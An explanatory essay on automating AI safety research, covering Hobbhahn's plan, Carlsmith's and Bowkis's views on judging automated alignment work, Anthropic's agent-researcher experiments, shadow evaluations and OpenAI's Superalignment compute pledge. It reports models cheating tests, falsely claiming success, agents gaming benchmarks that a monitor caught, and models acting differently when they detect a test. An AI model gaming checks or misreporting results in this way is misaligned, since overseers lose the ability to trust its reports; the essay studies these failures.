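In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn gave people in AI safety advice similar to what Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had written for everyone who works on existential risk, and went through their work almost task by task. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, meaning secretly pursuing their own goals while appearing to cooperate. He mainly argues that people should already be using AI for safety work, because current models can do some of it.

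Hobbhahn thinks AI safety researchers will have to automate their work sooner or later. Safety gets less attention than capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful and which companies are going to automate. Safety researchers who keep doing everything by hand will fall further behind.

### Why not wait and ask an AI to solve alignment?

Hobbhahn gives three reasons why a company shouldn't plan to wait until it has an AI that can replace one of its top researchers and then tell the AI to solve alignment. The company would be giving the AI a lot of power without knowing whether it shares the company's goals. The instruction is too vague, and a more specific one would be more likely to get a useful result. And the AI might produce a plan so complicated that nobody could tell whether it was good, unless people had already worked out how to judge such plans.

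Part of the preparation is deciding what counts as progress. Once AI can do safety research about as well as a top human researcher, a company could run thousands of copies at once and get thousands of proposals, with little time to read each one. Researchers would have to choose between them largely by measurements that are hard to cheat, since a model might exaggerate its results or behave well only during tests. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay suggested giving each measure version numbers, like published software, so that nobody compares scores from different versions. The commenter also suggested keeping part of the test private and rewarding people who find ways to raise the score without making a model safer.

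Hobbhahn also wants researchers to write down well-defined projects that they can hand over later. When many experiments can run in parallel, he thinks it might make sense to spend a lot of time writing proposals instead of carrying them out. This works less well when each experiment depends on the last.

Hobbhahn wants all this done early because the important period may be short. He finds it plausible that three months to three years will largely determine whether AI is the best or the worst technology humanity has ever built. Anything people settle beforehand leaves them more time to think during that period.

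### Automating a procedure and automating research

Hobbhahn distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI carries out a procedure that people designed, from research automation, in which AI does the research, including coming up with the ideas.

In Hobbhahn's plan, a pipeline starts with a simple procedure. People then make it more sophisticated and give the AI more knowledge of the field. Later, AI agents build large parts of new techniques while people still do most of the conceptual work. Finally, the agents also do the narrow conceptual work, and people steer and check. Hobbhahn thought in 2025 that many safety pipelines were ready for this, though he expected the timing to vary by field.

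He was much more sceptical about research automation, which he expects to go through these stages:

| What AI can do | How good its new ideas are |
|---|---|
| Help with basic tasks, such as extending a list of examples | Not good |
| Well-defined projects of 30 minutes | Mostly useless |
| Well-defined projects of 4 hours | Hit-and-miss |
| Projects of 8 hours or more, even loosely defined ones | Pretty useful |
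| Projects of several months, even loosely defined ones | As good as a top researcher's |

METR's time horizons are a poor guide to where current agents belong in this table, because the last two stages require an agent to handle a loosely defined project and come up with ideas worth testing.

### An example: building tests

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model will hide a mistake from the person it works for. It could ask the model what it would do after deleting a customer's file by accident. Anthropic showed in 2022 that language models can write large sets of simple questions like this, and Hobbhahn reports that the practice has become normal. But a model may give the right answer and still behave differently when it is doing the work. His plan for better tests has four steps:

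1. AI builds whole environments instead of short questions. For the company, this could be a simulated office computer with files, emails and a job in which something goes wrong.
2. People give the AI more of what human test-builders know, for example by showing it good existing tests or training it on them.
3. Agents build and improve tests around the clock from a general description. Hobbhahn imagines a million complex scenarios. People still do the threat modelling, which means working out what a dangerous AI might do and how.
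4. The agents do the threat modelling as well.

Research automation would go further by having AI study testing methods, including how to design tests and how to bring out everything a model can do.

Hobbhahn thinks AI might be able to do much of this work at least one model generation before it can automate AI research in general, because building tests is a narrower skill. A weaker model can build tests of how a stronger model tends to behave. Testing what a stronger model can do is harder, though software can sometimes check an answer that no current model can find.

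A model that realises it is in a test may behave well for that reason alone, so researchers also need a way to measure or reduce this awareness before they rely on the results. Automation can make the problem worse. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reveals the test to the model by naming a file "scheming_test.py", which a human researcher would be unlikely to do.

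Checking a million scenarios at five minutes each would also take one person about 42 working years. Checking a random thousand would take about two weeks and give a good estimate of how many of the million are broken. But checking a sample would not reveal a danger that none of the million covers, so threat modelling is the last part people should hand over to AI.

### Which work loses its value first

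The table sorts safety work by how soon AI is likely to make human effort on it obsolete. Most of the examples come from Hobbhahn.

| Exposure | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced quickly | Routine tests, attacks that look for a model's weaknesses, labelling, small variations on a known experiment | People already have a procedure and can tell whether it worked |
| Replaced more slowly | Threat modelling, choosing problems, inventing new approaches, judging results | It is hard to specify what a good answer looks like |
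| Not sped up much by thinking alone | Physical security, organisational habits, company politics | Equipment, behaviour or consent has to change |

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, includes both kinds of work that AI can take over. One routine job is labeling features, which are internal patterns that respond to particular inputs. An AI can look at those inputs and suggest a label. It can also swap one component of a known method for another and rerun the experiment. Inventing a new approach is much harder, partly because researchers have struggled for about five years to agree on how to judge one.

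Physical security can take months or years to improve, however quickly a machine designs the improvement. Changing how a company behaves is slow too, especially if a start-up has to become as careful as an army. Hobbhahn also gives the example of a safety method that needs a very large training run. Researchers may have the method ready but not get the computing power, because everyone else in the company wants it at the same time, so they would need to win support for the run well in advance. In *Building AI Research Fleets*, Goldhaber and Hoogland similarly argue that whole organisations have to change how they work before they can run large numbers of automated researchers, and that it isn't enough for individual researchers to use AI tools.

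Hobbhahn expects AI systems that match top human safety researchers to make almost all of this preparation obsolete. He calls this being "bitter-lessoned", after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. He still wants to do the work to gain a lead of at least a few months or years, so that each AI system can immediately help make the next one safer.

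Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and needs four months to build automated tests for it. If the company starts building on release day, it can use the tests for two months before the next model arrives, compared with six months if they are ready on release day. The next model might be able to rebuild the whole system in an afternoon, but by then the company would have had four extra months of testing. Under the do-now-or-wait test, nearly all the value of this work comes from having it early.

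This argument is convincing for pipelines that can adopt a new model with little rebuilding, as some coding tools do on the day a model comes out. It is weaker for software that compensates for one model's faults. It also depends on people starting early enough, and one commenter thought the infrastructure alone could take more than two years.

Hobbhahn wants to find safety methods that reliably improve as people spend more on computing power. He suggests giving a small organisation $2.5 million to test one: $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing power for experiments, and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each costing twice as much as the last, up to $200,000. If safety improves predictably along the series, the funder pays for larger runs. If it doesn't, the organisation closes or tries something else. This would be a cheap test, but it depends on having a trustworthy measure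 of safety.

### Does human expertise add to machine research or multiply it?

Some people in AI safety think research today hardly matters because they expect most of the important work to happen at "crunch time", shortly before AI becomes extremely powerful. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argues that they are assuming an additive model, in which solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it, machines do more, and only the total counts. In a multiplicative model, people supervise AI researchers as a professor supervises doctoral students. The better the supervisors understand the subject, the more useful work they get out of the machines.

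Suppose a researcher can finish one project this year, and machines will later produce 1,000 projects' worth of work. On the additive model, her project raises the total from 1,000 to 1,001. Now suppose people can direct and judge the machines only well enough to use 10% of their output, or 100 projects. If she spends the year studying instead and this raises the share to 11%, the field gets 110 usable projects, so her year adds ten projects instead of one. These figures are invented, but Gietelink Oldenziel also suggests that expertise gained today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time.

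The result depends heavily on how much of the machine work her expertise applies to. If only a twentieth of the 1,000 projects are in her subject, the extra percentage point is worth half a project, and she should have finished her own project instead. In practice, she would also learn something from doing the project, so the choice is less stark.

One commenter therefore preferred to work on scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people would struggle to judge unaided. These methods would help with every subject. In the example, raising the usable share from 10% to only 10.2% across all 1,000 projects would add two usable projects. The commenter also doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold research back for long. Another participant objected that fundamental research has to come first because nobody can measure how much safer such methods make an AI.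 Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, this participant noted, range from 0.0001% to 99%. The commenter replied that a company only needs to compare options, for instance by asking whether its safety team is equally worried about two plans for using a model.

Poor supervision could make the multiplier negative, because a supervisor who can't tell right answers from convincing wrong ones may do worse with AI than without it. Another participant in the discussion found language models useful only for questions whose answers he almost knew already, since they usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one.

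The multiplicative model also gives a reason to continue research that is decades from practical use. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can direct AI better along lines of research they already understand, so partial progress now can be valuable. David Demitri Africa draws a similar conclusion for funders, arguing that if theory is slow to automate because it is hard to check whether someone has simplified a problem in the right way, then mathematicians and theorists who can do so should become much more productive with AI, and funding the right ones becomes a better investment.

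Both models probably describe part of research. A mathematical result with a good Lean proof adds to the total without much human expertise, but a result without such a proof is worth little until someone competent has read it. Safety researchers who want their expertise to last should therefore build it in areas that machines will take over slowly, such as threat modelling and judging results.

### Could people judge automated alignment research?

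In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at his goal of building AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. This should be no harder than building safe superintelligence directly, and if people could have solved the whole problem alone, such AI would help them solve it faster.

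But someone has to judge whether the AI's research is good. Even an AI that isn't scheming might tell its evaluators what they want to hear, cheat on the measure they use, or produce work they don't know how to judge. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. The senior colleague in the memo example does both, because she reads the memo and knows that the analyst is honest and usually careful. With an AI, she has less evidence about the process, so she has to catch more problems by reading the memo.

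How well people can evaluate research depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith describes three kinds:

- In "number go up" research, people look at whether a measurement improved, such as how often a model cheats.
- In normal science, people have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or check the mathematics.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can only think about it and argue. Philosophy is like this, and so is much work on threat models and overall safety strategies.

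People have a good record of judging normal science and a much worse one with philosophy, where disagreements can last indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore wants to automate experimental alignment research first, then use huge amounts of it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, if people can check a model's answers to easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train it on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones, which gives some evidence about how it will do on the hard ones. Automated researchers could run many experiments like this, as well as experiments on scalable oversight and interpretability.

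Hobbhahn also worries that alignment, a young field, has few experts and few examples of excellent work to train AI on, and that companies may not put in enough effort, computing power or time. He therefore wants them to restrain capabilities research even if they succeed in automating safety work.

In a comment on Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader on the forum LessWrong argued that normal science relies on conceptual thinking more than Carlsmith allows. The reader had found two measurements of how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. The reader's explanation was that one measurement rested on a false assumption that nobody had stated. Carlsmith agreed that spotting this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that once somebody has suggested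 the explanation, an experiment can probably test it.

The reader then made the better point that a researcher can usually check an AI's claim that a paper has overlooked something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that companies face the same difficulty when they ask AI for better model designs, so they have strong commercial reasons to solve it. That is some comfort, but a company that misses a better design loses money, while one that misses a flaw in a safety argument may release a dangerous system.

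Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute develop this worry into the most serious reply to Carlsmith. They also set scheming aside, but still think automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe. Researchers can't release an advanced AI to see whether it does harm, so they have to use indirect evidence and judge how much it shows. Even seemingly routine experiments involve such judgments, including which behaviour to look for and how to read an ambiguous result.

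Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors to be harder to catch in AI research than in human research. Training rewards AI for work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones the judges miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, and produces so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Current models already make errors that are easier to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

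Sound studies can also mislead people if they share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. Suppose, for illustration, that people initially put the chance of scheming at 50%, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety double with each one, reaching 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide no more evidence than one. The odds are then only 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is 33%. Papers by copies of the same model are especially likely to share assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues find that existing methods of scalable oversight don't deal with this well.

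Carlsmith had already accepted that a safety case, the overall argument that a system is safe to use, is partly conceptual. He was cautiously optimistic that people could do most of the conceptual part themselves for the first automated researchers. His optimism looks reasonable while the evidence is a few dozen studies, but much less so once agents produce thousands. His plan to start with experiments still makes sense, since people will need better evaluation methods in any case. Bowkis and colleagues suggest some of these experiments, such as giving non-experts AI help with questions that normally only experts can judge, then having experts mark the answers. In the meantime, researchers can choose problems that avoid the difficulty. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used benchmarks set in advance, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether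 a fix had worked.

### Which research will speed up first?

Carlsmith considers it very possible that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that success in capabilities research eventually shows up in revenue, whereas people have to judge alignment for themselves, and that companies can recover from a failed capabilities experiment.

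In January 2026 a forecaster compared five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research to estimate which would speed up first. The forecaster expects most of the capabilities areas to reach ten times today's pace before safety research does. If capabilities research reached that speed in 2030 and alignment research only in 2032, capabilities research would make 20 years' progress at today's pace in those two years, and alignment research perhaps two years' worth.

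The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as the length of its tasks and how much it depends on new insights, and combined the ratings with scores from three AI models. A higher score means the area is easier to speed up. The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research. The software that turns models into agents scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. Tests for dangerous capabilities scored highest among the safety areas, at 5.93, which was above one capabilities area, improvements to the first and largest stage of training.

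The forecaster spent about a week on the estimate and warned that the weights were very uncertain. The two heaviest factors nearly cancel out. Clear feedback favours capabilities research by about 4.1 points. Safety gains about 3.6 points because it depends less on computing power, which extra machine labour can't easily replace. Most of the remaining gap comes from the need for insight, the risk of scheming and companies' commercial interests. Giving the shortage of computing power a little more than twice the weight would reverse the average result.

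One reply to the forecast was that capabilities researchers will lose some of their advantage in feedback. As agents take on tasks that last weeks or months, testing whether a new agent is better will take longer, while many safety experiments will still take minutes or hours. Another reply was that some safety work benefits from quantity, so even mediocre AI can help. Both replies make the order less certain, but neither applies much to alignment theory, where clear feedback is hard to get at any speed.

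The order isn't fixed, either, because safety researchers can turn more of their problems into ones with a clear measure of success, and publish notes and failed experiments for AI to learn from. Hobbhahn wants companies to use new systems for safety work first, and the forecaster suggests this could last a month before anyone uses the model to improve capabilities. If a model made safety research ten times faster, that month would produce ten months of work at today's pace. It would produce much less if, as forecast, the first models to speed up capabilities research tenfold can't yet do the same for safety.

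## Experiments with automated safety researchers

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 used Claude Opus 4.8 to test how well AI agents do research on AI. In one, agents at Anthropic found better fixes for known faults in AI models than experienced safety researchers had proposed. In the other, agents spent six days on each of two open research questions and wrote papers that experts rejected outright.

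### Ten failures with a score

For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, meaning model behaviors that developers and users don't want. All ten already had public benchmarks.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised, for example as role play |
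| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or other data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes about them |
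| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of success instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, the experiment used a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five research agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each research agent read the survey and the others' results, picked a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed, so that it couldn't invent the reasoning afterwards. A separate copy of Claude read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip, sent it to a separate program for scoring, and started again.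 The agent knew which benchmarks were used for scoring but never saw their questions.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model was honest in 60% of test cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on each. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the three shares multiplied together. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.63. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

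According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Two earlier studies also had positive results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak.

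### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods under the same rules. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the tests of general ability.

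An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Anthropic could therefore get around 150 tested ideas from agents for roughly the price of one untested idea from a researcher.

But the researchers could not test their methods. They wrote down a method, somebody else implemented it, and they had no chance to fix what went wrong, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. Chen and colleagues also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, with more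 time and more reason to try hard.

Taking the best of 150 attempts also overstates the agents' performance, because some of the winner's lead will be luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average.

The agents' lead on deception is also smaller when they are compared with the best human proposal. Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also says Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human one, which would put the best human proposal at roughly 60% to 70%. That proposal and the agents' winning method relied on the same principle of training the model to give the answer it would give without any pressure.

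More surprisingly, human ideas didn't help the agents. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so in Gietelink Oldenziel's terms, human expertise multiplied the agents' output by about one. In a separate test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas broadened the search at first, but the agents converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts.

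That applies only to expertise given as a starting idea. Both groups of agents had read the same published research and relied heavily on it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique. People had also decided which failures to study and how to measure them.

### What a held-out test has to show

A model can get better at a set of benchmarks without getting better at anything else. To rule this out, researchers hold out a test that nobody uses while developing the method. This test should measure the same failure in different material. For example, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection tested a model that was using tools, which the other benchmarks did not.

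For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This result seems to depend on agents having several benchmarks to work from. When agents optimised for only one prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2% on another and made the model worse on a third (−12%). With a single jailbreak benchmark, agents could also score well by making the model refuse harmless requests.

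Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another by inventing scenarios and talking to it, and a judge scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The top-ranked method reduced the prompt injection score from 8.7 to 2.1. It reduced the deception score only from 7.5 to 5.7, and a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well. Past a certain point, a higher benchmark score may not mean a safer model.

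All ten chosen methods also reduced the models' scores for following instructions, by up to 12 percentage points. The check for lost abilities missed this because its tests were too small to reliably catch a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. One version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability.

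To support a claim about models that people use, held-out tests would have to show that the improvement lasts through the long further training that companies give their models, which the study didn't test. They would also have to show that it extends to related failures with a different cause. For example, a model that no longer lies under pressure may still lie when someone instructs it to, and the held-out benchmarks deliberately left such cases out. For a fair comparison with people, both sides should be able to revise their methods before facing a test that neither has seen.

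In another experiment, closer to real use, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This is an impressive result for so little data, but here Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The full training also has to deal with much more than ten failures.

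A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the benchmarks in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed. The monitor probably caught most cases because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

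### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work that no program could score. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how a model for tabular data can detect that new data no longer resembles the old.

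An agent got the central question of each paper, $3,000 for model use, and credit for chips. The original authors then graded the paper the agent wrote as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They also surveyed the literature and wrote complete papers. The team had polled twelve collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The team thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to its own early ideas, but it scored one finished paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 (strong reject).

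The agents went wrong when early results were disappointing. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of results from small experiments, and then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that leap "highly non-scientific".

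Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer. The reviewer never accepted a draft, and it found many of the flaws that the authors later named. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome, except that the agent spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days.

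Since both experiments used Opus 4.8, the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. In Anthropic's study, a poor method got a low score within about an hour, and the agent could see which other methods had done better, so it didn't have to decide whether its approach was worth continuing. In the shadow evaluation, a weak result could mean that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small, and the agents were too quick to assume the first. They also had to work out which of the AI reviewer's criticisms were fatal, and they tended to fix the minor ones.

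More attempts would not have helped much either. An agent can try 150 methods and keep the one with the highest score, even if it has no idea why that one works, but if it writes 150 papers, somebody has to judge which is best. Carlsmith raised this difficulty with evaluating results. Kirgis and colleagues solved it by finding people who already knew the subject thoroughly, but no such people exist for a safety question that nobody has answered yet.

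The rejected papers were also fairly easy to reject. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish a research programme that recognisably fails to find a solution from one that produces compelling results with undetected critical errors. The shadow evaluation produced the first kind of failure, which is less dangerous. As agents get better at writing papers, their mistakes may become harder to detect while they are still common.

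Two papers are very little evidence, however, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had six days for work that took people months, and they had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and companies have since released better ones. But it isn't clear that the weakness has gone away, since none of the six models Epoch AI tried in November, including two of the newest, met its standard for employees.

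### How the companies measure themselves

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. That is probably true, but it means relying on companies to assess their own progress.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Claude's share can also grow without people doing less work. If people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one, and Claude then takes on 34 more that nobody would otherwise have done, its share rises from 1% to 26%.

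Anthropic's risk report from the same August makes a more modest claim, that AI has significantly sped up the company's AI research but not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The two claims are compatible. If AI fully took over 26% of the work and did it instantly, the bottleneck formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35, and people still have to check what it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

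In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Agents that need help can still be very useful. However, the figure covers only successful tasks, so it doesn't measure how much time people lost on failed ones. It also doesn't distinguish tasks that needed one quick correction from those that needed substantial help.

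Surveys asking people how much AI helps them aren't a reliable alternative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assesses Anthropic's February risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI speeds up research substantially before it can automate all of it.

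No independent organisation publishes a regular series on how much AI research AI does. METR's time horizons are independent, but they measure how agents perform on set tasks. Shadow evaluations are too laborious to repeat every month, since the team spent over a hundred hours on the agents' logs alone, according to AI as Normal Technology. A better series would probably need an independent auditor working inside the companies, who could pick projects at random, have people rate them, and keep the same definitions from year to year.

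### Could AI research run without people?

Experts' forecasts differ widely. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Building a successor without humans is much more demanding than leading a quarter of the work under supervision.

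The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the workshop report, found that participants disagreed about how far automation would go partly because they started from different assumptions, and that new data might not resolve the disagreement. The two experiments suggest why, since someone who expects full automation can treat Anthropic's result as typical and the rejected papers as a shortcoming that better models will fix, while someone who expects people to remain the bottleneck can say that agents have automated the easy part and that the remaining part will now determine how fast research goes.

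The disagreement depends a good deal on how much progress in AI comes from improving a known score. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know, and that the skills they tested may not be essential for building better models. If they aren't, Clark could be right even if agents still write bad papers. That would offer little reassurance about safety, because deciding whether a new system is safe enough to release takes judgment, and no benchmark completely answers that question.

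### Work to stop doing by hand

Some safety work has already lost most of its value as human labour because machines can do it. When a failure has several good benchmarks, it no longer makes much sense for a researcher to spend weeks searching for a training method that improves the scores. The same is true of testing small variations on a published technique, much of the engineering for experiments, and first drafts of literature surveys. Under the do-now-or-wait test, having a person do these tasks has close to zero value unless the person is learning from them.

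Agents that had only one benchmark to work from found methods that didn't generalise, and some failures are too new or too rare for any benchmark to exist. Since the agents' best method for deception did no better under Petri than a middling one, a researcher with a spare month would probably do more good by developing another independent test of deception than by trying to beat that method. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, so someone has to keep replacing them.

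Checking automated safety research requires different skills from those that agents have made abundant. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand to make sure that the answers were right and that the model was showing the failure rather than misunderstanding the question. People who do this work need to know what the failure looks like and enough statistics to recognise when the best result was due to luck. They also need to read an agent's code and logs with some suspicion.

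Open-ended research still needs people at nearly every point where the agents in the shadow evaluation failed. A supervisor has to notice when an experiment was too small to rule out an idea, decide which criticism matters, and tell the agent to start again while money remains. An experienced researcher could have done this five hours into the personas project, when the agent stopped exploring with most of its six days left.

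## OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research

Automated safety researchers need chips as well as supervisors, but the companies that own the chips also want to use them to serve paying customers and train stronger models. For a safety team inside an AI company, the buy-in that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend mostly means a share of the chips. OpenAI's safety researchers appeared to get such a share in July 2023.

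That month the company announced the Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one. The team would train this researcher with scalable oversight, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Then it would run the automated researcher on a vast scale. That last step needed a great deal of computing power, so the company also promised computing power for the work.

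### What 20% meant

OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Within weeks, The Information's column *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* described the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources for the new team.

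The promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date", which excluded every chip the company obtained after July 2023. OpenAI called the team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute. It also gave no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of it in the fourth.

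Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 supplied 100 units of computing power a year, and its total use doubled annually, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the readings of the promise differ.

| Reading of the promise | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20 units, 20% of the total | 20 units, 2.5% of the total |
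| 5% of it every year | 5 units, 5% of the total | 5 units, 0.6% of the total |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1 unit, 1% of the total | 17 units, 2.1% of the total |

In the first year, safety researchers get twenty times as much computing power under the most generous reading of the promise as under the least generous. By the fourth year, when automated researchers could presumably make the best use of computing power, safety research gets less than 3% of the company's total under any reading.

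### How the team ended

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised amount. Its computing power came out of the company's ordinary budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team did publish an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew's April 2026 summary of a New Yorker investigation, the team's share of computing power was around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

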